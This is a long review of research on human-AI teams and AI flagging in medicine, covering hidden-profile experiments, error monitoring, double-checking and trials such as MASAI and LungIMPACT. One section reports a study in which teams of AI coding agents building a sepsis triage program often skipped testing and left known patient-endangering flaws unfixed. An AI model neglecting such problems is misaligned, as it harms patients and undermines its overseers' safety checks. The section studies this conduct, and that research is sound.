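An AI's flag is unshared information only when the person has missed the problem. In the Stockholm study of head scans, the first radiologist had already found a bleed on about nine in ten of the scans that the product AI-C correctly flagged. Only the other 17 correct flags would have given her new information, and nothing in her own reading supported them.

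Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested what happens when an AI has facts that some teammates lack. They had 81 teams of students choose the best of four pilots for an airline. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot, Alex, that had all the facts. The rest had two people and a version of Alex that had only the facts a third person would have had. The researchers didn't tell participants how much information Alex had.

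| Team | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Three people | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three people and a fully informed AI | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 8 of 28 (29%) |

Allowing for team size, teams with the partly informed AI discussed its unshared facts about three times as much as the all-human teams discussed the same facts when a person held them. This may be because the AI could repeat its facts in writing, while people had to rely on memory. But the discussion didn't improve the teams' decisions. In all eight teams that chose correctly, at least one person had preferred the right pilot from the start.

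Zercher and colleagues blame distrust. Participants trusted the partly informed Alex less than the fully informed one (3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale), which the researchers attribute to nobody being able to confirm its unshared facts. But the partly informed Alex also recommended the wrong pilot, because its own facts supported that choice. To succeed, a team had to accept its facts and reject its conclusion, which is hard to do in half an hour. The model was GPT-3.5, now very old, though a newer model with the same partial facts could easily have drawn the same conclusion. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants trusted Alex less because its facts were unshared or because they sensibly doubted its bad advice.

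People may discount an AI's evidence mainly because they think too highly of their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions. Overconfidence in their own information explained more of this than underconfidence in the AI. If the same is true of radiologists, showing them how often they miss bleeds might do more to make them take the software's flags seriously than telling them how good it is.

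Most flags are also easier to check than a fact in a hidden profile. A radiologist can look at the outlined spot and see the bleed, which then becomes shared information, but members of an airline's committee can't look inside a colleague's folder to check whether a candidate concentrates well. The discount should therefore be smallest for flags that a second look can settle. A good test would give people the same correct but unshared fact from either a colleague or an AI, with and without a way to check it. Zercher's experiment didn't use this design.

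### AI that draws out what people have noticed

An AI can also help a team pool information without noticing anything itself. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the online chat without knowing anything about the candidates. After each message, it scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate, and it intervened only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. It wrote to everyone in half of these groups and to members privately in the other half.

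Of the 46 groups without the facilitator, 15 (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when its messages were public and when they were private. Groups without the facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, while groups that received public messages mentioned 2.3. Private messages had no clear effect on how many of these facts groups mentioned, but groups that received them repeated shared facts about half as often.

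Pooling may not explain the whole gain. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer.

In *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, Hsu (2026) reports a less favourable result. Groups of three people had an AI agent in their chat, and the most accurate groups were those whose agent stayed out of the discussion. An agent that only asked questions brought out more unshared facts but seemed to overload people. One that only pulled the discussion together was popular but drew out too little information. Combining the two roles worked better than their separate effects would suggest. Córdova's facilitator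 may have done better because it also combined several kinds of help and stepped in only when it was likely to be useful.

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams with access to a diagnostic AI. Teams that used it as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already among the better teams. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of language models also fail at hidden profiles, so replacing the people with AI doesn't remove the problem.

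### Can an AI be part of a team's memory?

A team benefits from a member's special skill only if the member has that skill, the others recognise it, and they hand over the right work. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work. They found that the users had a fair idea of what the AI was good at, but the AI had information about the users' expertise only within a single conversation. One user said that starting a new chat was "always like a restart". The users also checked the AI's answers in a way they wouldn't check a trusted supervisor's.

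Makers can change this by designing a memory into the product. *Hivemind* (2026) describes AI memory systems that automatically record decisions, the reasons behind them and lessons from past failures. A product that receives only today's scan has no such memory, so it can't flag small bleeds more readily for a radiologist who often misses them but rarely misses a fracture. It also has no record of what she has already seen. The German mammography product partly solves this last problem, because it receives the radiologist's verdict before it issues any alert.

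A capable AI might also weaken the memory that people share. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) argues that software developers keep track of who knows what by asking each other questions, so a developer who asks an AI instead of her colleagues may lose track of what they know. This argument is still theoretical.

People can learn what an AI is good at by using it or by reading about it, but they learn different things each way. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people directed an AI agent in a simulated search mission. Participants who had read documentation understood the agent's design more accurately than those who had practised with it, but those who had practised were more willing to let it run automatically. Most participants found the exact formulas too complicated to use.

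Knowing how an AI works is less useful to its teammates than knowing where it fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) by telling people how well an AI performed on particular kinds of item when spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. These descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better than they were. This is the best evidence so far that specific warnings can work where the general ones tried in flight simulators and mammogram experiments often didn't. However, the AI gave an answer for every item, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would search harder where they knew an AI tended not to flag anything.

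This kind of knowledge goes out of date much faster for software than for a colleague. Suppose an AI finds 80 of 100 bleeds, and the 20 it misses are all thin ones near the top of the head. A radiologist who knows this searches there carefully and finds 15 of them, for a total of 95. An update then raises the AI's own count to 88, but the 12 it now misses are near the base of the skull, where she has learned to rely on it. If she finds only 3 of those, the total falls to 91, so the team does worse with the better AI, at least until she learns the new pattern. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows that a more accurate update can reduce a team's performance by failing in places the user doesn't expect. A colleague who switches from reading spine scans to chest scans will probably mention it, but an update notice seldom lists the kinds of bleed the software has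 become worse at finding.

### How far the comparison with teams goes

In 2022, the US National Academies published *Human-AI Teaming*, a report on what such teams would need. Its committee was willing to treat AI as a member of a team but argued that people should stay in charge. It also warned that the AI of the time performed badly in situations its makers hadn't prepared it for. AI has become far more capable since then, so that warning has aged less well than the committee's advice on research. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) write in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that the committee asked for models of trust that account for the particular task, how team members interact and how trust changes over time. They responded with a framework that follows trust through successive phases of a team's work.

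Others question whether "human–AI team" describes a single kind of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers and sorted the teams into five types, which differed in things like who led and how much members depended on each other. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at a building entrance, while in another, two people and an AI took aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type carry over easily to another.

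Time is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues think an AI could support a team's memory by keeping track of the team's evidence, assumptions and reasons, but they stress that someone has to design it to do so. Hour-long experiments can hardly show whether this works. Liang's groups did well because they had learned the job together, whereas Zercher's students had at most 30 minutes with Alex. A radiologist may use the same software for years, so she has much more time to learn how it behaves, at least as far as its flags show.

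## How well do human teams catch one another's errors?

Team members still make mistakes when they share information, so members of good teams also check one another's work. Researchers have studied what makes colleagues in human teams check and speak up, and how much a second check adds. An AI that flags oversights does a similar job, but they have tested only some of these findings with AI.

### Watching a colleague's work

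In *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, Salas, Sims and Burke (2005) reviewed 20 years of research and proposed five core components of teamwork, two of which concern errors. Mutual performance monitoring means keeping track of colleagues' work while doing one's own, to catch slips early. Backup behaviour is the help that follows, such as giving feedback, assisting with a task or finishing it for someone who is overloaded. For example, if an assembly-line worker doesn't fully tighten a screw, the product may fail unless someone further down the line notices and gets it fixed.

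Salas and colleagues propose that monitoring works only in teams whose members trust one another and share an understanding of what each of them is supposed to be doing. Members can't recognise a mistake without that understanding, and if trust is missing they may feel that their colleagues are checking up on them. A member who steps in when nobody needs help also neglects her own work, much as a radiologist loses time to a false alarm.

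Monitoring is hard to study because it leaves no trace when nobody makes a mistake. A nurse who checks a colleague's work and finds nothing wrong looks the same as one who never checked. Checks by software are easier to study because it can record every item it examines. The green tick in Penda's AI Consult shows a clinician that the check ran, but not whether the model would have noticed an error.

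### Can a team have too much trust?

Teams whose members trust one another tend to perform better. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found an average correlation of 0.30. If trust and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60% of teams with above-average trust would also perform above average, compared with 40% of the other teams. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for past performance, so success leading to trust probably doesn't fully explain it.

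Claus Langfred found that trust can also do harm in "Too Much of a Good Thing?" (2004), a study of 71 self-managing teams of MBA students. Members of high-trust teams monitored each other less, and their teams performed worse if members also had a lot of freedom to work on their own.

In *How Does Trust Affect the Performance of Ongoing Teams?*, de Jong and Elfring (2010) studied tax consultants who worked together in ongoing teams. They report that trust improved performance partly because members of trusting teams monitored each other more. These members also put in more effort.

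Both results can be true because trust affects monitoring in two ways. People who trust a colleague see less need to check her work, but they also find it easier to point out a mistake, and she finds it easier to accept the correction. The second effect probably matters more when people work closely together. ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary of the meta-analysis, reports that trust seems to matter least where members can work fairly independently, which is also where Langfred found harm. An average correlation of 0.30 is consistent with more trust making performance worse in some teams.

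A radiologist and a flagging AI resemble Langfred's teams more than the tax consultants, because they examine the scan separately and she can't watch the AI search. Trusting the AI can still make her check less. It may also make her more willing to accept a correct flag, but it can't make the software point out more of her mistakes, so she benefits less from trust than she would with a colleague.

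### Why good teams report more errors

A team can't correct an error that nobody mentions. In a 1996 paper, Amy Edmondson described a patient who came out of heart surgery with a bag of lidocaine, a drug for irregular heartbeats, hanging instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. An evening nurse found the mistake more than 24 hours after the patient was admitted. By then, at least six professionals had been responsible for the patient.

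Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer drug errors. She found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her paper. Across eight units in two hospitals, detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. The rate was higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74).

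Edmondson thought the better-led hospital units had higher recorded error rates because their staff were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking largely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". The rate of errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while the rate of those that investigators also found in patients' charts correlated at only 0.31. With eight units, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they detected, so her data don't show that the open units were safer.

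They do show why a count of reported errors is a poor measure of safety, since the count depends on both how many errors people make and how many come to light. Counts of AI flags have the same weakness. Suppose radiologists at one hospital miss 100 bleeds a year and their AI flags 30, while those at another miss 40 and their AI flags 36. If the radiologists accept every correct flag, the second hospital will record more caught errors, even though only 4 bleeds go unnoticed there, compared with 70 at the first.

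A fall in the number of flags is just as ambiguous. People may be making fewer mistakes, an update may have made the AI less sensitive, or users may have learned what triggers a flag, as some of Penda's clinicians may have.

How managers use the count could also change how people respond to flags. An accepted flag records that someone missed something, so a hospital that ranked radiologists by accepted flags would give them a reason to dismiss correct ones. Penda's managers instead showed clinicians how many red alerts they had left unresolved, which gave them a reason to respond.

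### What a second nurse adds

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the correct dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse knows that answer and only confirms it, and can easily repeat the first nurse's mistake.

Double-checking is common, but there is little good evidence that it works. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. Across all 13 studies, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of the medicines they were supposed to. Only three studies reported whether the second nurse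 checked independently or was primed by the first, and none measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per thousand medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, or about one error prevented for every 1,160 medicines. These rates don't show whether the first nurse was equally careful in both cases. If she was, the second nurse caught only about 29% of her errors. If she relaxed because a colleague would check her work, the second nurse caught a larger share, but some of those catches merely made up for the extra errors.

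Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. The study covered 298 nurses and more than 1,500 patients, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* from PCHSS, an Australian research centre. Primed double checks were very common but reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with single checks, according to the study's conclusions as quoted by IVTEAM, a nursing website. The study was observational, so a small benefit could be hidden if nurses double-checked the more error-prone medicines.

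A second nurse's signature reveals little about how she checked. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and warn that researchers often count a check as done if someone documented it. Nurses skip checks when they are busy, when no colleague is free or when the risk seems low. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and each nurse may rely on the other to check carefully. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, the typical participant carried out only one of the seven steps in a double check.

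None of this shows that properly independent checks fail. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, argues for keeping such checks but using them judiciously in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies of community pharmacies in which a second check found mistakes in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases. Roughly half of these mistakes could have been significant. The figures don't include errors that both people missed.

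### Why more checkers may add little

One reason teams miss errors is social loafing. In a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found that people tend to put less effort into a task when they share it with others. They loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual contribution, when the task mattered to them, or when they expected their partners to do badly. The last finding suggests that people may loaf more when they work with an AI that has an excellent reputation.

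The other main reason is that checkers may miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose each checker, working alone, would miss 10% of 1,000 errors. The table shows how many errors would get past one, two or three checkers under different assumptions.

| | One checker | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, unrelated misses | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Each misses 20% when sharing the job | 100 | 40 | 8 |
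| Full effort, but nobody can see 50 of the errors | 100 | 53 | 50 |

In the second row, loafing doubles each person's miss rate, but two checkers still do much better than one. They would do worse only if each missed more than 32% of the errors, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 10%. In the third row, everyone works as hard as before, but a second checker removes fewer than half of the remaining errors and a third removes almost none.

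Managers can reduce loafing by making people's individual work visible, but this won't help with errors that everyone on the team would miss. A checker that tends to miss different things might catch some of these. In Stockholm, AI products flagged eight bleeds that two radiologists had both missed, and a third radiologist might well have missed some of them too.

### What changes when the checker is an AI?

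An AI has no career to protect, so it can flag a senior doctor's mistake as readily as a trainee's. It also doesn't get tired or skip a check because the ward is busy. But career concerns can still affect how people respond to its flags. Some radiologists felt obliged to follow up false aneurysm flags for legal reasons.

An AI's check isn't always independent, either. Software that reads a scan without the radiologist's report checks it independently, but AI Consult's check is primed because it reads notes that already contain the clinician's diagnosis and treatment. Its earlier version sometimes endorsed a wrong treatment in the notes. A language model that had to suggest a treatment before seeing the clinician's might catch more of these errors, though it would probably also flag more harmless differences of opinion.

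People may shift responsibility to an AI as nurses do to each other, but the evidence for this is indirect. Experiments on omission errors show that people miss more when they rely on an aid, but students who inspected circuit boards after a robot felt about as responsible as those working alone. Chen and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the accountability structures that help people make sense of a colleague's errors. A hospital can ask a radiologist to explain a missed bleed but can't hold software to account in the same way. If she leaves part of her job to the software, there may be nobody accountable for that part.

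Researchers disagree about how much human-team research applies to AI. *The big five model of teamwork and human autonomy teams* (2026) reports a debate over whether the model by Salas and colleagues is still relevant to teams that include autonomous systems. The lesson with the most direct support is that people check better before they see another checker's results, since Kunar's students missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the aid's marks. Several experiments also indicate that people monitor less when they have a reliable partner. The comparison between reported errors and AI flags is still an analogy, although the arithmetic behind it holds for any checker. The suggestion that an AI's good reputation encourages loafing is also an analogy, because Karau and Williams reviewed studies of people working with people.

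### When AI agents leave a problem to each other

In what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of only AI agents.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that met the cost limit could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of the 100 had sepsis, that program would miss at least half of the cases, so the two goals were incompatible.

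In some runs, a single agent built the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that all used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two of the other models and 5 points or less with the other two.

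The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams using Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data or to discover that it endangered patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility well, but it is a statistical association, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome.

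Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. Naming one of them as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more, though the benefit varied between models. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification alone brought a smaller gain and didn't lead to more testing, so the researchers infer that it made the agents more cautious.

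A higher safety score doesn't always mean agents caught more mistakes. A program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases but ignore the cost limit, so some of the improvement may reflect a different trade-off between safety and cost. The results also varied by task. When agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less clearly. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised one model's teams above the single agent's ethics score.

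These agents had no careers to worry about, so fear can't be the only reason team members leave problems alone. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also do damage. But a problem that falls outside everyone's task may then be left alone. Something similar could happen in a hospital where the radiologist is responsible for her reports and the manufacturer for its software, but nobody is responsible for the bleeds that both miss. The hospital could make one person responsible for those bleeds, with authority to have unflagged scans re-read and to change the software's threshold. This approach worked for the agents, but their teams included no people, so whether it would work as well in a hospital is unknown.

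## Which trials show that AI flags help in practice?

In randomised trials, clinicians working with AI have found more cancers on mammograms and more growths in the bowel than those working without it. Whether their patients end up healthier is much less certain. Many other studies report large numbers of problems found, but how well they show that AI helps in practice depends on whether people worked with the AI during the study and what the researchers compared them with.

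### Four kinds of study

In a retrospective test, researchers run an AI on old cases whose outcome they already know. This costs little and, with the right records, can give a good estimate of the conditional catch rate. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a test on 55,589 mammograms from French screening, where a second radiologist rereads mammograms the first has passed. The second readings led to 183 more recalls and 12 more cancers. (The article credits the AI with these recalls, but that must be a mistake, because it also says the AI rated one of the 12 cancers low-risk.) The AI put 77% of all the mammograms in its low-risk group but only one of the 12 cancers. It therefore caught 11 of the 12 cancers that the first radiologist missed and the second found, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 62% to nearly 100%.

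Nobody works with the AI in a retrospective test, so the results can't show how people would respond to it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 examinations. If radiologists read only the examinations the AI rated high-risk, they would do about 70% less reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. That assumes they would still find the same cancers in the examinations they read.

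In a controlled reader study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of 220 women's mammograms. An AI had done half of these first readings and other radiologists the rest. The researchers knew which women had cancer, so they could count every first-reading error that the four radiologists corrected or let through. The four corrected 19.1% of the errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, and 13.6% when they didn't.

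The weakness of such studies is their unusual mix of cases. In this one, 85 of the 220 women had cancer. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results to a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer, and still estimated that radiologists would recall 17% of women after a human first reading and 21% after an AI first reading. Radiologists in the Swedish trial MASAI recalled about 2%. Reweighting adjusts the proportion of women with cancer, but the radiologists had made their decisions in a study where cancer was common.

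The other two designs take place in ordinary work. In a prospective study of disagreements, people do their jobs, the AI examines the same cases, and someone reviews the cases where they disagree. A randomised trial compares similar patients with and without the AI, or with the AI used in two different ways.

### LiON and the missing comparison

LiON is an AI system that looks for cancer on liver CT scans. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which LiON served as an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. Staff found 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked, 15 of them malignant. They amended 37 reports and referred 22 cases to a team of specialists.

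These were real oversights in real patients, unlike those in most studies of flagging. But the trial had no comparison group without the AI, so we can't tell how many of the 15 cancers doctors would soon have found anyway, perhaps on a follow-up scan. The radiologists may also have searched less carefully because they expected the AI to check their work. If so, they would have found some of the 51 lesions without it.

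The abstract doesn't give the number of false flags, but the trial's staff should have it. According to Biotech Hunter's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, they document every disagreement and its outcome. The number matters because staff had to review each false flag. If LiON wrongly flagged 1% of the scans, they reviewed about seven false flags for each malignant lesion they recovered, or about 69 if it wrongly flagged 10%.

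A retrospective study with a similar limitation, *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, describes 37 patients in whom an AI marked a malignant lesion before any report mentioned it. In 12 of them, the reviewing radiologist couldn't identify the lesion without the AI's help. But the researchers had excluded 163 of the 200 flagged cases for reasons they set in advance, so we can infer little from the remaining 37 about how often a flag would be useful in routine practice.

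LiON's trial met its main goal, but that was a high score for accuracy in diagnosing cancer, not a benefit to patients. The hospital that ran it now plans a randomised trial, according to Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*. The new trial will compare how many significant malignant lesions radiologists miss with and without AI, which the first trial did not do.

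### Interval cancers in MASAI

Counting interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, gives a delayed measure of what breast screening as a whole missed. The count doesn't depend on anyone reviewing flags, because it includes these cancers whether or not an AI flagged the mammogram.

Interval cancers are an imperfect record of what radiologists missed, because some weren't visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a similar review of 46 cancers. Radiologists judged 8 to be clear misses, saw slight but significant signs of another 10, and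 saw nothing on the mammograms of 19.

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening, which combined triage with prompts. In the AI group, only mammograms with the top risk score, 10, went to two radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
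| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial succeeded. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. But the interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

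Much of the coverage was less careful. AusDoc titled its article *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. Lund University, which ran the trial, announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The same goes for the smaller numbers of invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and large interval cancers (38 against 48), which the researchers reported only descriptively.

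MASAI was too small to show whether AI flags reduce interval cancers. If a third of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group had been visible at screening, and AI had led radiologists to half of those, the total would have fallen to about 78. By a rough calculation, a trial would need to be six times as large as MASAI to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, aims to recruit 700,000 women, which is about that size.

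The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. Sensitivity here means the share of known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Adding the interval cancers gives 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number.

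AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers surfaced during the two years of follow-up. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have surfaced later or never. Either way, they raise the sensitivity. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found at screening rather than from the drop in interval cancers.

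### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Critics of screening worry that AI will increase overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Whitaker (2025) made this objection in *AI in breast cancer screening may do more harm than good*, a year before MASAI's final results. He accepts that AI finds more cancers, but by his figures, mammography overdiagnoses three women for every one whose life it saves. Doctors can't tell which cancers are harmless, so they treat them all, exposing women to the harms of surgery and radiotherapy. Whitaker would rather researchers used AI to identify the tumours that don't need treatment.

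A 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets the MASAI results differently. It takes the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial offers some further support for this view, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern.

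The reply is reasonable but not decisive, because dangerous cancers caught early and harmless ones can both be small and invasive. Later screening rounds could help show which kind the extra cancers mostly are. If AI mostly found cancers earlier that would have surfaced anyway, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds, and the gap of 65 should shrink. If the gap persists over many years, much of it is probably overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint in MASAI, so the effect on both is unknown.

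### Triage or prompts?

MASAI can't show which part of the AI support helped radiologists find more cancers. The marks may have drawn their attention to things they would have overlooked. Radiologists may also have read a mammogram more carefully when they knew it had scored 10, or read everything more carefully because they had fewer to read. Some of these effects could have offset a loss, such as cancers that one radiologist working alone missed but a second would have found.

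A trial with four groups could separate the effects of triage and prompts by giving radiologists one, the other, both or neither. Without such a trial, a clinic that wants only the prompts can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, versus 5.01 without it. This suggests that AI support during reading can help even when AI isn't used to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, though the gain is probably smaller than the 29% increase in MASAI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI changed the number of cancers found by only about 4%. The review averages the results of the three trials but advises against using that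 average, because the trials tested different uses of AI.

### Faster flags without faster diagnosis

A flag can also change how soon someone looks at an X-ray. In the English trial LungIMPACT, the AI product qXR examined chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. On randomly chosen days, it also notified the hospital of abnormal X-rays so that staff could report on them first. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays from five hospital trusts.

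In LungIMPACT, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34 with AI prioritisation, but patients didn't get a diagnosis any sooner. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with and without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in a statement from University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026). In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Only 172 patients in LungIMPACT had a same-day scan.

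People reporting on the X-rays could see the AI's marks in both groups, so the trial tested only the order of reading. It says nothing directly about whether the marks helped anyone notice a cancer. But the researchers also compared the AI's output with the radiology report for the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer:

| Radiology report | AI | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
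| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

Of the 86 cancers in patients whose X-rays people had reported as normal, the AI had marked something on 53 (62%). This isn't quite a conditional catch rate, because the AI's marks could concern something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart. People could also see the marks when they wrote their reports, so these 53 cases may include useful flags that somebody saw and dismissed. So far, Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error.

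LungIMPACT also gives figures on false flags, which LiON's abstract omits. The AI and the human report disagreed about at least one finding on 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found that 4,994, or 19%, called for some action. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, apparently because it adds 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) Most of the 4,994 were matters for the patient's family doctor. The experts suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, about one in 39 of those they reviewed, and 232 of these patients received that diagnosis. Only 86 cancers in the whole trial had a normal X-ray report, so people must have already reported most of the 232 patients' X-rays as abnormal for some reason.

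### Examining the same patient twice

Colonoscopy allows a more direct count of what people miss. In a tandem trial, doctors examine the bowel twice, and researchers randomly choose whether the first examination uses AI. Any adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) found only in the second examination was missed in the first. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* explains that the second examination is used only to estimate the miss rate, so the first examinations still give a fair comparison between working with and without AI.

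*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials. In those that were tandem trials, doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* lists a Japanese trial at four centres with similar miss rates of 36.7% without AI and 13.8% with it.

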